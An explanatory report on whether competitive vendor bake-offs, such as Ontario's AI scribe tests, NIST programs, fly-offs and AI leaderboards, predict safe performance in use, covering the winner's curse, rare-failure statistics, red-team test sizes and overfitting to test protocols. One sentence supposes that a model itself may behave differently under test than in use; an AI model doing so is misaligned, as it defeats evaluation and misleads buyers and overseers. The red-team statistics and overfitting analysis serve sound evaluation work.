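# Whether competitive vendor bake-offs predict safe performance once AI systems are deployed

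## What a vendor bake-off is and what its result is taken to show

A vendor bake-off is a test in which rival vendors' systems do the same tasks under the same rules so that a buyer can choose among them. Buyers of aircraft and weapons call it a fly-off or a shoot-off. Public agencies and companies have used such contests to choose face recognition software, drones, chatbots and programs that write up doctors' notes. Buyers who then purchase the winning system infer from its win that it will work safely for them.

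Roe, Novak and colleagues (2020) come close to stating that inference in *Challenge-Based Acquisition*, a handbook for US government buyers from the nonprofit MITRE. They write that a product that can meet the challenge "is the needed capability". This holds only if the challenge resembles the job closely enough, so they tell buyers to design a test whose criteria, once met, prove that the product does what the buyer needs. That is a demanding standard for a test, but they make a good case against awarding contracts on written proposals, as most agencies do. Doing so rewards vendors for flawless documents with optimistic projections, and the product then often falls short. A demonstration is better evidence than a proposal, but it remains unclear how well it predicts a product's performance outside the test.

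### From requirement to fielding

*Competitive Processes in Government Contracting* (Edwards, 2003) describes choosing a contractor as essentially information processing, in which the buyer collects facts about the competing firms, assesses each firm against stated criteria and ranks them. In a bake-off, the facts come from test tasks. The buyer writes a requirement, invites vendors, sets the tasks, scores the results, makes an award and puts the product into use. Roe and colleagues divide this process into nine steps, including planning the contract before the contest and reducing the number of entrants as it proceeds.

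The Canadian province of Ontario used this approach to select AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, designed the process with the health ministry and two provincial health bodies, tested the products, and recommended 20 of them to doctors in 2024. The result was a list of approved vendors, not a single winner. The test included two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. The province's auditor general reviewed the results in 2026 and found inaccuracies or omissions in all 20 products. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine had invented patient information, 12 had recorded something incorrectly and 17 had missed key details.

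The test had caught the errors, but the scoring gave them little weight. The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of the total score, while a business presence in Ontario made up as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Much of the rest of the score was based on information from the vendors themselves. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), written by doctors for Healthy Debate, describes the agency's reliance on unverified vendor claims as a bigger finding than the invented facts.

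Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, as answering that the errors arose while the province was reviewing the scribes, and not "in operational use with doctors". That is a fair description of when the errors occurred. But it works as a defense only if a scribe's performance in a simulated visit is no guide to its performance in a real one, and in that case the province had no reason to test the scribes that way before approving them.

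### The main forms

Some bake-offs have no closing date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition algorithms from any vendor that submits one, and in July 2026 it opened a similar program for AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program grades models on data exclusive to it, and *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists its first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. A standing test is not tied to a particular purchase, and buyers later consult its ranking for uses the testers may never have considered.

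The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, routinely tests the performance of leading models before awarding multi-year contracts. It runs these tests for USAi, a platform that offers agencies several vendors' chatbots, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.

In a prize challenge, a sponsor sets a hard task and rewards whoever achieves it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did this with its Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. Entrants passed through a paper round, an inspection, a field demonstration and a qualifying event before the race, and DARPA repeated the contest until a vehicle completed a course of more than 100 miles through the Mojave Desert. Such a result shows that somebody can do the task. Agencies often want to buy the winning system afterwards,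 but Roe and colleagues report that the agencies find this slow and arduous, partly because of how the contests were structured.

In a fly-off, the military tries out rival prototypes before it commits to buying one. The best-known example is the Air Force's Lightweight Fighter program, which was structured to meet the US Congress's demand for a "fly-before-buy" approach. It began in January 1972 with a price goal of $3 million per aircraft and no commitment to production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition* describes it as a technology exploration, in which each company flew its own one-year test program. The Air Force nevertheless bought the winner, as the F-16. Competing prototypes are still preferred under US law for major weapons programs, and the recent Drone Dominance contests apply the idea to small attack drones. Official guidance on prototypes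 is more modest than the inference buyers draw from a fly-off. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists benefits including lower technical risk, early feedback from troops and the discovery of *potential* reliability problems. The guide also advises that a prototype project try to answer one question at a time.

In a paid pilot, the buyer hires several vendors for small-scale work before committing to one. Maven, a Pentagon program that searches imagery for possible military targets, gave relatively small contracts to several AI vendors before making larger purchases. The Pentagon can also pay for prototypes through other transaction agreements, contracts outside normal procurement rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A pilot is closer to real use than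 any other form of bake-off, but it shows only the performance that the contract allows the buyer to measure. Officials told GAO that Maven's early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, and the program is now adding performance metrics before it awards follow-on work.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

These forms differ in who pays and what the winner gets, but how much of the real setting the test includes matters more for predicting performance in use. The standard terms for this come from biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) distinguished technology, scenario and operational evaluations, and international standards bodies later wrote separate testing rules along the same lines. The doctor's note can illustrate all three.

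A technology evaluation tests an algorithm alone on stored data. For a scribe, the tester would run every vendor's software on the same archive of recorded consultations and count the factual errors in each draft. Every vendor takes the same test, and the tester can repeat it the next year. Phillips and colleagues consider the best tests of this type to be open competitions run by an independent group on data that entrants have not seen. However, the test leaves out conditions of real use, such as a badly placed microphone or a doctor having to read the draft between patients.

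A scenario evaluation tests a whole system with people or equipment in a staged setting. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes one held over three days in February 2025 at the simulation center of the US veterans' health system. Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients, and some scripts added a translator, a family member or a noisy interruption. Two rival scribes recorded every encounter at the same time. Staged tests can expose faults that stored data conceals. In a 2022 Department of Homeland Security trial, 575 volunteers walked past face recognition systems in small groups, and about 97% of the errors came from the cameras and 3% from the matching algorithms, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. A test that started from good stored photographs would have missed nearly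 all of these errors.

An operational evaluation tests a system where it will be used, with its real users. Singapore General Hospital evaluated an AI scribe it had built this way, in its outpatient clinics, for five months from December 2024. The scribe handles English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that the observed consultations were only in English, Mandarin and Malay, so the evaluation produced no evidence on Tamil or Cantonese.

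Phillips and colleagues give the example of an operational evaluation that tests system X on the people who enter secure building Y. The result applies only to that system at that building. A buyer would most like to have this kind of evidence, but it is the hardest to get in time because no entrant is yet in use at the buyer's site before the contract is awarded. Other buyers' results seldom substitute for it. For face recognition, the Bipartisan Policy Center found no independent body that ran operational tests across varied settings and published the results.

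### Order, level and rare failures

A buyer can read three different claims into a result: the order of the vendors, the level of performance to expect, and the rate of rare harmful failures. A little algebra shows how differently a contest supports the first two. Write vendor *i*'s test score as

$$s_i = q_i + c + e_i$$

where *q* is the vendor's performance in use, *c* is the part of the gap between test and use that all entrants share, and *e* is the part peculiar to that vendor. A quiet test room that flatters everyone goes into *c*. A test script that happens to suit one vendor's software goes into *e*, as does luck. Subtracting one score from another gives

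$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

and the shared gap has disappeared. A test can therefore be far too easy and still put the vendors in the right order, provided that it is too easy for all of them alike and that the vendor-specific gaps are small next to the real differences.

A crossover trial, in which each physician tries both products, can sometimes rank them even with few participants, because each physician's own habits largely cancel out of the comparison. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a crossover trial of two AI scribes, DAX and Abridge, with 18 emergency physicians. DAX scored 39 on a scale of note quality and Abridge scored 36.5, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.011).

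A product's level of performance in use is harder to predict, because the vendors' shared gap between test and deployment remains in each score. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six scribes used in Canadian primary care, rated their notes good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Quality also varied with the number of speakers, the amount of stray conversation and the complexity of the patient's condition. A clinic whose patients bring relatives and have several illnesses should expect different quality from that in the test, and it can't tell from the score how large the difference will be.

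A contest can rank vendors correctly on typical quality without showing which of them will hurt someone, because rare failures hardly affect the score. Suppose a scribe leaves a drug allergy out of one note in every 1,000. A test of 18 notes then has a 98% chance of containing no such omission, and a test of two conversations has a 99.8% chance. More than 5,000 Ontario physicians use scribes. If each saw 20 patients a day with this one, it would omit about 100 allergies daily. A rival that made the mistake a tenth as often would look the same in the test, and could lose because its prose was clumsier. A larger test wouldn't help much if the scores were averaged, since even a score of zero on every thousandth note would lower the average by only a tenth of a percent.

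A total score can favor the notes that scored lower on accuracy. In the trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an ambient scribe. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, 37.06 to 34.6 out of 40, mostly because they were more thorough and better organized. On accuracy they scored slightly lower, 4.67 to 4.83 out of 5. Eighteen pairs are too few to show whether a difference that small is real, but a buyer who saw only the totals would not know to check.

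### Safe performance

Safe performance here means that the whole system, together with the people who operate it, avoids harm in use. An error in a draft note is not yet harm, because the doctor may catch it before signing. A scribe that makes frequent, glaring mistakes could therefore be safer than one that makes a few plausible ones. Human review does not guarantee safety, though. Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* warns that reviewers tend to over-trust a machine's output, and that nobody should assume without testing that they improve the result. Tech Newsday reported no known cases of patient harm in Ontario, which may mean that doctors corrected the notes, or that nobody traced a harm back to one.

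A high bake-off score can fail to predict safe performance in the field for several reasons. The buyer picks the highest score, which partly reflects luck. Vendors can tune a product to the test. The test may use cleaner inputs than the job provides, or a different operating point (the threshold that sets the balance between false alarms and misses). The scoring rules may give safety little weight, as Ontario's did. A vendor may build its contest entry by hand and then have to manufacture thousands. After the award, the vendor may update the model or the buyer may change its safeguards, so that the system in use is no longer the one tested. A vendor, or the model itself, may also behave differently under test than in use. The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance addresses some of these problems. According to GAO's summary, agencies should test on data that vendors cannot access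 and that resembles the data in use as closely as possible, and should keep evaluating after the award. However, NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

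## Why a winning score overstates the winner and says little about rare failures

A buyer who picks the highest scorer in a bake-off should expect the product to do somewhat worse in use than it did in the contest. This holds even if every vendor is honest and the test closely resembles the job, because the top score is usually partly luck. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Among close rivals, luck can also decide who wins. A contest is also a poor test for rare failures, because a product can complete it without failing and still have a substantial failure rate.

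### The winner's curse

A vendor's score relative to the contest average is its true quality (*q*) plus noise peculiar to that vendor (*e*), because subtracting the average removes the gap that all entrants share. The noise averages zero across all vendors but is positive on average for the winner, because the luckier of two equally good vendors is more likely to finish first.

Suppose ten vendors enter. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of such vendors lie within 3 points of the average, and noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 4 points. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 7.7 points above average.

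Most of that lead is luck. The variance of the scores is 25, and only 9 of it comes from real differences between vendors. A vendor's expected quality is the same fraction of its lead:

$$E[q_i-\bar q \mid s_i]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s_i-\bar s)=\frac{9}{25}\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

The buyer should therefore expect the winner to be about 2.8 points better than average, not 7.7. That estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so there is about a one-in-eight chance that a vendor with this score is worse than average. The choice between the top two is even less certain. On average the runner-up scores 2.7 points less than the winner, but a gap of that size implies a difference in quality of only about 1 point, and there is a 39% chance that the runner-up is the better product.

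Adding vendors makes the winning score more misleading and the winner better:

| Vendors | Winner's score above average | Winner's expected quality above average | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

So the winner's curse is a reason to discount the winning score more heavily when many vendors enter, not to invite fewer. A longer test also helps. If all the noise came from the draw of test cases, four times as many cases would halve it to 2 points. The winner of a ten-vendor contest would then score 5.5 points above average, with an expected quality 3.8 points above average. But adding more cases of the same kind doesn't correct for a script that suits one vendor.

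*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that in any decision that ranks options by uncertain estimates, the chosen option will tend to disappoint, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for a choice among three options, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If neighboring options differ by one standard deviation, it is 0.54, which the original article understated as 0.22, and the buyer picks the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by three, it is 0.07, and the buyer picks the best option 98% of the time. The expected disappointment is therefore small when one product is far ahead and largest when good products are nearly level, as finalists often are.

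A winning score can make deployment less safe by leading the buyer to check the system's work too little, even if nobody has misled the buyer. A clinic that sees an AI scribe win with very few errors may decide that doctors can skim its notes. If part of that low error count was luck, the clinic has cut its checking too far.

### Luck on language model leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks for language models. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, on which 173 systems had scores in February 2026. Because the true scores are unknown, the researchers simulated the contest 5,000 times. Each time, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked all the systems on that draw, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They then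 scaled the average excess to a test of 500 tasks.

After correction, the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified fell from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction is small, but so are the leads on this benchmark. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. In the redrawn contests, the two leaders each finished first about 30% of the time, and the third-place system did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading tier whose order the test can't determine. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier.

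The largest corrections, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. Purchasing contests can be much smaller, as in Ontario's test of AI scribes, which had two simulated conversations.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the leader on the other half. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The correction can overshoot when one model is clearly better than the rest. It adjusts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contained, which hiding the test set from vendors does not remove. The tasks may still not resemble a buyer's job.

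A larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), found much more movement at the top. It analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the model-sharing platform Hugging Face scored models on six benchmarks. The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates a general ability, common to all six benchmarks, from skill at any single one, and allows for each AI model's size, type of tuning and submitter. Of the original top 1%, which would be about 40 models, only one stayed there when they ranked the models again by general ability.

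The other models were not necessarily just lucky. The noise that Hardy and colleagues remove includes skill at one benchmark, such as following instructions exactly, which a buyer may want. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, which they attribute to unobserved differences in training rather than chance. The result shows that a place at the very top depends heavily on which abilities the ranking counts.

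Defenders of leaderboards can reply that most of the order survived, since the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.86 and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Xu and colleagues' results also support this reply, because a leading tier of 13 out of 173 systems excludes the other 160. A contest can therefore be good at eliminating weak products even if it is poor at choosing among strong ones. A buyer who uses it to draw up a shortlist, and then chooses among the finalists on other evidence, relies on the more dependable part of the ranking.

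The reply is less reassuring about the winner. If noise affected strong and weak models alike, a correlation of 0.86 would leave nearly half of the top 1% in place. Only one model stayed in the top 1%, while 64% of the bottom 1% stayed there. This suggests that the distortion is concentrated at the top, possibly because some developers built their entries to do well on those six benchmarks.

### Predictive validity

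Predictive validity is how closely scores or ranks in a test agree with later performance in use. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a complete reversal. In the ten-vendor example, the correlation between score and true quality is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}=\frac{3}{5}=0.6$$

On average, the truly best of the ten vendors would be 4.6 points better than the mean, and the contest winner would be 2.8 points better, or 60% of that. Under these assumptions, predictive validity is the share of the possible gain that a buyer captures by choosing the winner.

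Nobody observes true quality in use, however. A buyer who wants to check the contest has to compare it with field records, such as complaints, incident reports or audits of a few cases, and these are noisy too. Call the share of a measure's variance that reflects real differences its reliability, *R*. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{test}}\,R_{\text{field}}}$$

The test in the example has a reliability of 0.36. If the field records have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between the two will be about 0.42, even though the test and the job call for exactly the same quality (*r*<sub>true</sub> = 1). Noise in the field records makes the contest look less predictive than it is, but noise in the contest makes the buyer more likely to pick the wrong vendor, because the buyer has to choose by the noisy score.

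A further difficulty is that field records exist only for products that somebody bought. The losers go home, and nobody learns how they would have done. The remaining vendors have similar scores, which leaves little variation for field performance to follow. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *u* is the standard deviation of scores among the purchased products divided by that among all entrants, the correlation among the purchased products is

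$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If contest scores and performance in deployment have a true correlation of 0.6 across many entrants, a buyer who deploys only the top-scoring half will see a correlation of about 0.41, and one who deploys only the top tenth will see about 0.29. A buyer who deploys only the winner cannot calculate a correlation. So a weak relation between contest scores and later complaints among approved products is only weak evidence against the contest. A winner that performs well is also only weak evidence for the contest, since the losers might have performed just as well.

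An analyst can use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation for all entrants, but only with a good estimate of how much selection narrowed the range. Psychologists who study hiring tests have the same problem, because employers have job ratings only for the people they hired. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier analyses had systematically overcorrected for the narrowed range, which made the tests look more predictive than the evidence warranted. It is better to get field results for some losers as well, for example by piloting a few products from different parts of the ranking.

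Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want leaderboards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, to put predictive validity ahead of average score. They define it as the correlation between ranks on the benchmark and ranks on cases outside it, and propose three tests of increasing difficulty:

- Rank the agents on some of the benchmark's scenarios and see whether the order holds on the rest.
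- Rank them on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the requests, rename the machines, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and see whether the order changes.

Patel and colleagues' main evidence comes from a 149-team contest in industrial maintenance, which scored agents on a public leaderboard and then on a hidden evaluation. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, although average scores fell by 11.3 points. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, and they treat this result as suggestive only. The comparisons cover a small fraction of the entrants. If those were the stronger teams, the narrower range of ability would have lowered both correlations.

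The paper states in advance what its argument needs to survive. Among other conditions, the correlation has to stay below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, and the top three agents have to drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials. The 0.85 threshold is high for a buyer's purposes. By the estimate above, a contest with a correlation of 0.8 would still give a buyer about 80% of the gain from choosing the best product. A correlation below 0.85 would therefore show that the winner is uncertain, but the contest could still be useful.

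A correlation describes a whole set of entrants, so it can't by itself place one agent above another. To rank agents, Patel and colleagues suggest a score that subtracts penalties for unstable rank and uneven results from an agent's average, but they have not yet settled the weights. Their figures show how well one test predicts another. They have no data connecting any ranking to outcomes in real operations, such as incidents, false alarms or how often human operators override the agent, so it is still unknown how well either test predicts safe operation.

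### The rule of three

Everything so far concerns typical performance. Contests usually record no rare failures, and the buyer needs to know which failure rates that result rules out.

Suppose a drone completes 81 test flights without a dangerous failure. If the true rate of such failures is *p* and the flights are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>. The largest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. For *n* trials,

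$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. For 81 flights it gives 3.7%, or about one failure in 27 flights. A drone that fails once in every 100 flights would have a clean record in such a test 44% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a trial did not find. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. The same question applies to a bake-off, because zero recorded failures may only mean that nobody checked for them.

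Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests in which testers send harmful requests to a language model and count the harmful answers. If the model fails once in every 100 trials on average, a test needs 299 trials to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. It needs 2,995 trials if the rate is one in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is one in 10,000. At 81 flights a day, the drone would need just over a year to make 29,956 flights.

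AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to give good evidence about failures that happen 1% of the time. If a model gives no harmful answers on it, that puts an upper limit of about one in 174 on its failure rate. The set is much too small to test for failures that happen one time in 10,000, since a model with that failure rate would give no harmful answers in 95% of test runs. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish the upper limit instead of reporting that they saw no harmful answers.

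The buyer in a bake-off also wants to know which vendor fails less often, and finding that out takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 trials per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. By the same method, distinguishing a rate of one in 10,000 from half that rate takes about 370,000 trials per vendor. Few bake-offs could include that many trials, so most can't rank vendors on rare failures.

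A clean record is even weaker evidence when the buyer chose it from several vendors, because of the winner's curse. Suppose ten vendors each make 81 flights, and all ten have a true failure rate right at the rule's limit. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets one. A buyer who picks the cleanest record from ten therefore loses the protection of the 95% standard. To restore it, the buyer has to raise the 3 in the rule to about 5.3, which raises the limit for 81 flights to 6.5%.

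The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and they often aren't. Testers may write many prompts from one template, or fly the same aircraft again and again. If trials come in groups of size *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard correction divides the number of trials by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 81 flights came from three drones, with 27 flights each and a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.6, so the test provides only as much information as about 22 independent flights. As a rough guide, the plausible failure rate rises from 3.7% to about 12%.

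Even a large test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kinds of cases it contained. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Most users are not trying to cause harm, so this does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent deliberate attacks. But a result with no failures on these benchmarks puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, unless the buyer has another reason to think the two rates are similar.

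Skilled attackers can also provide better evidence without more trials. Kaur considers a team that would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. If the team tries and fails, that result is nine times as likely with the safe system as with the unsafe one. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The attackers' whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts they send, because each attempt builds on the last. The calculation also depends on knowing the team's success rate against a system known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could be used to measure this rate, but that almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

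## Overfitting to the test protocol

A vendor overfits to the test protocol when it raises its score by fitting its product to features of the test, and the gain disappears outside the test. Unlike the winner's curse, which can arise from luck alone, overfitting results from what vendors do. They often do it in good faith, since fixing whatever lost points last time is ordinary engineering. Vendors can overfit by submitting repeatedly and learning from the scores, by training on data like the test's, by entering a version built for the contest, or by trying many variants in private and publishing the best.

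### Repeated submissions with feedback

Suppose a buyer holds back *n* test cases that no vendor has seen and scores *k* entries on them. If the vendors fix all their entries before anyone sees a score, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far luck can move the scores. With at least 95% probability, every entry's test accuracy lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

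of its true accuracy on cases of that kind. For 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.4 points for one entry, 2.0 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million. The number of entries hardly matters because it appears inside a logarithm.

This guarantee fails once vendors see scores and change their entries in response. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes this adaptive setting as one in which the experimenter can run all the earlier models on the test set before designing the next. Each new entry then depends on the test cases, because the scores carry information about them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) pictures the possibilities as a tree. A test with *n* cases can return about *n* different scores, and each score may lead the developer to a different next entry, so after *k* rounds there are up to *n<sup>k</sup>* entries that the developer might have reached.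 A guarantee has to cover all of them:

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n+\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 cases and 100 rounds, the margin is now 21.5 points instead of 2.0. This is a worst case, but a deliberate attack can exploit much of the same weakness. A vendor with no product could submit 100 sets of random answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, reverse every set that scored below half, and then take a majority vote on each question. The combined entry would score about 79% on this test and 50% on any new one. With 10,000 questions, the same number of submissions would reach only 53%. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) notes that a leaderboard that reveals every score has no defense against this type of attack, known as a boosting attack.

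Most developers change a prompt or a threshold, keep the change if the score rises, and try again. Some of the changes they keep improve the system, but others only raise its score on those particular test cases. Researchers call the resulting score inflation adaptive overfitting.

### The AssetOpsBench contest

The 149-team industrial maintenance contest discussed above was the AssetOpsBench challenge, run for the data science conference CODS 2025. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyzes its records. The contest's AI agents answered questions about industrial equipment, such as which chiller failures a given sensor could detect. Every entry used the same language model. On the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt that produces the agent's plan, and on the execution track they rewrote the code that carries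 out the plan.

Each team could make up to 50 submissions over seven and a half weeks. Teams never saw the 11 public-phase questions, but they got feedback on each submission: a total score, pass-or-fail results on six criteria for every question, and a breakdown of the agent's typical failures. The organizers then ran each team's best entry on 11 other questions, which produced the hidden scores.

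| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation of public and hidden scores | 0.62 or 0.69 | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues report a planning correlation of 0.62 as well as the one of 0.69. The lower figure has a p-value of 0.04, which would be consistent with a sample of the 11 teams that completed both tracks. By either figure, a team's public planning score was a useful guide to its hidden rank, though not to its hidden score. On the execution track, the average score hardly changed, but the teams' ranking did. The public leader fell from eight correct answers to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

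Thirteen teams and 11 questions are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. If an agent gets about 54% of such questions right, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, so a fall of three questions is unremarkable. Overfitting should also have lowered the hidden average, but on the execution track it fell by only 1.4 points. The planning track looks more like overfitting, but some of its drop could have come from harder hidden questions or from the winner's curse, since the organizers picked each team's top-scoring submission, which favors luck as well as quality. Most teams reached their top score within five submissions, which left little opportunity for tuning.

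The hidden questions also closely resembled the public ones. One public question was about which failures of Chiller 6 could be detected from its supply temperature, and a hidden one was the same but about temperature sensors in general. The questions Patel and colleagues list are mostly about the same chillers, although they describe the hidden phase as covering unseen classes of equipment. A real maintenance job would differ from the public test much more than the hidden questions did, so a buyer should not expect public scores to predict performance on the job any better than they predicted hidden scores.

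The prizes depended largely on the scores that teams had tuned to. Within each track, the public score counted for 60% and the hidden score for 30%. The remaining 10% was for semantic similarity, but the organizers left that score on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. The winner led by 0.227 points. Either correcting the scale or weighting the two tracks equally would have put the runner-up first. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in only 44%.

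### Special versions and private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. Because visitors keep bringing new requests, vendors can't simply memorize the test, but they have other ways to overfit to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigates these using records of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

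One way to overfit to a test is to train on similar data. A vendor that serves its own models to the arena sees the requests visitors send them, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. The researchers also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with requests like the arena's. The benefits on other tasks were limited, as expected if the model was overfitting to the protocol.

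Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI rather than by human votes, so the result does not show that arena data would double a model's success on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with arena scores. But that correlation is across models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on the arena's own requests. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps on this kind of request, but weaker evidence of how far it would move a model up the leaderboard.

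A vendor can also enter a version built for the contest. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the arena, and it took second place. The standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The arena's operators said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the 30-place gap exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Still, a buyer who chose the standard version because of the second-place ranking would have been relying on a different model's result.

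Meta denied training on test sets, which is a different accusation. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Private testing drew the most attention. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 variants anonymously in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. The vendors could withhold the poor scores. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result through the winner's curse, though some of the gain can be real if one variant is better than the others. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about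 100 points for only 10 variants.

Arena replied that these gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. It also denied favoritism, saying that any vendor may test as many variants as the system has room for.

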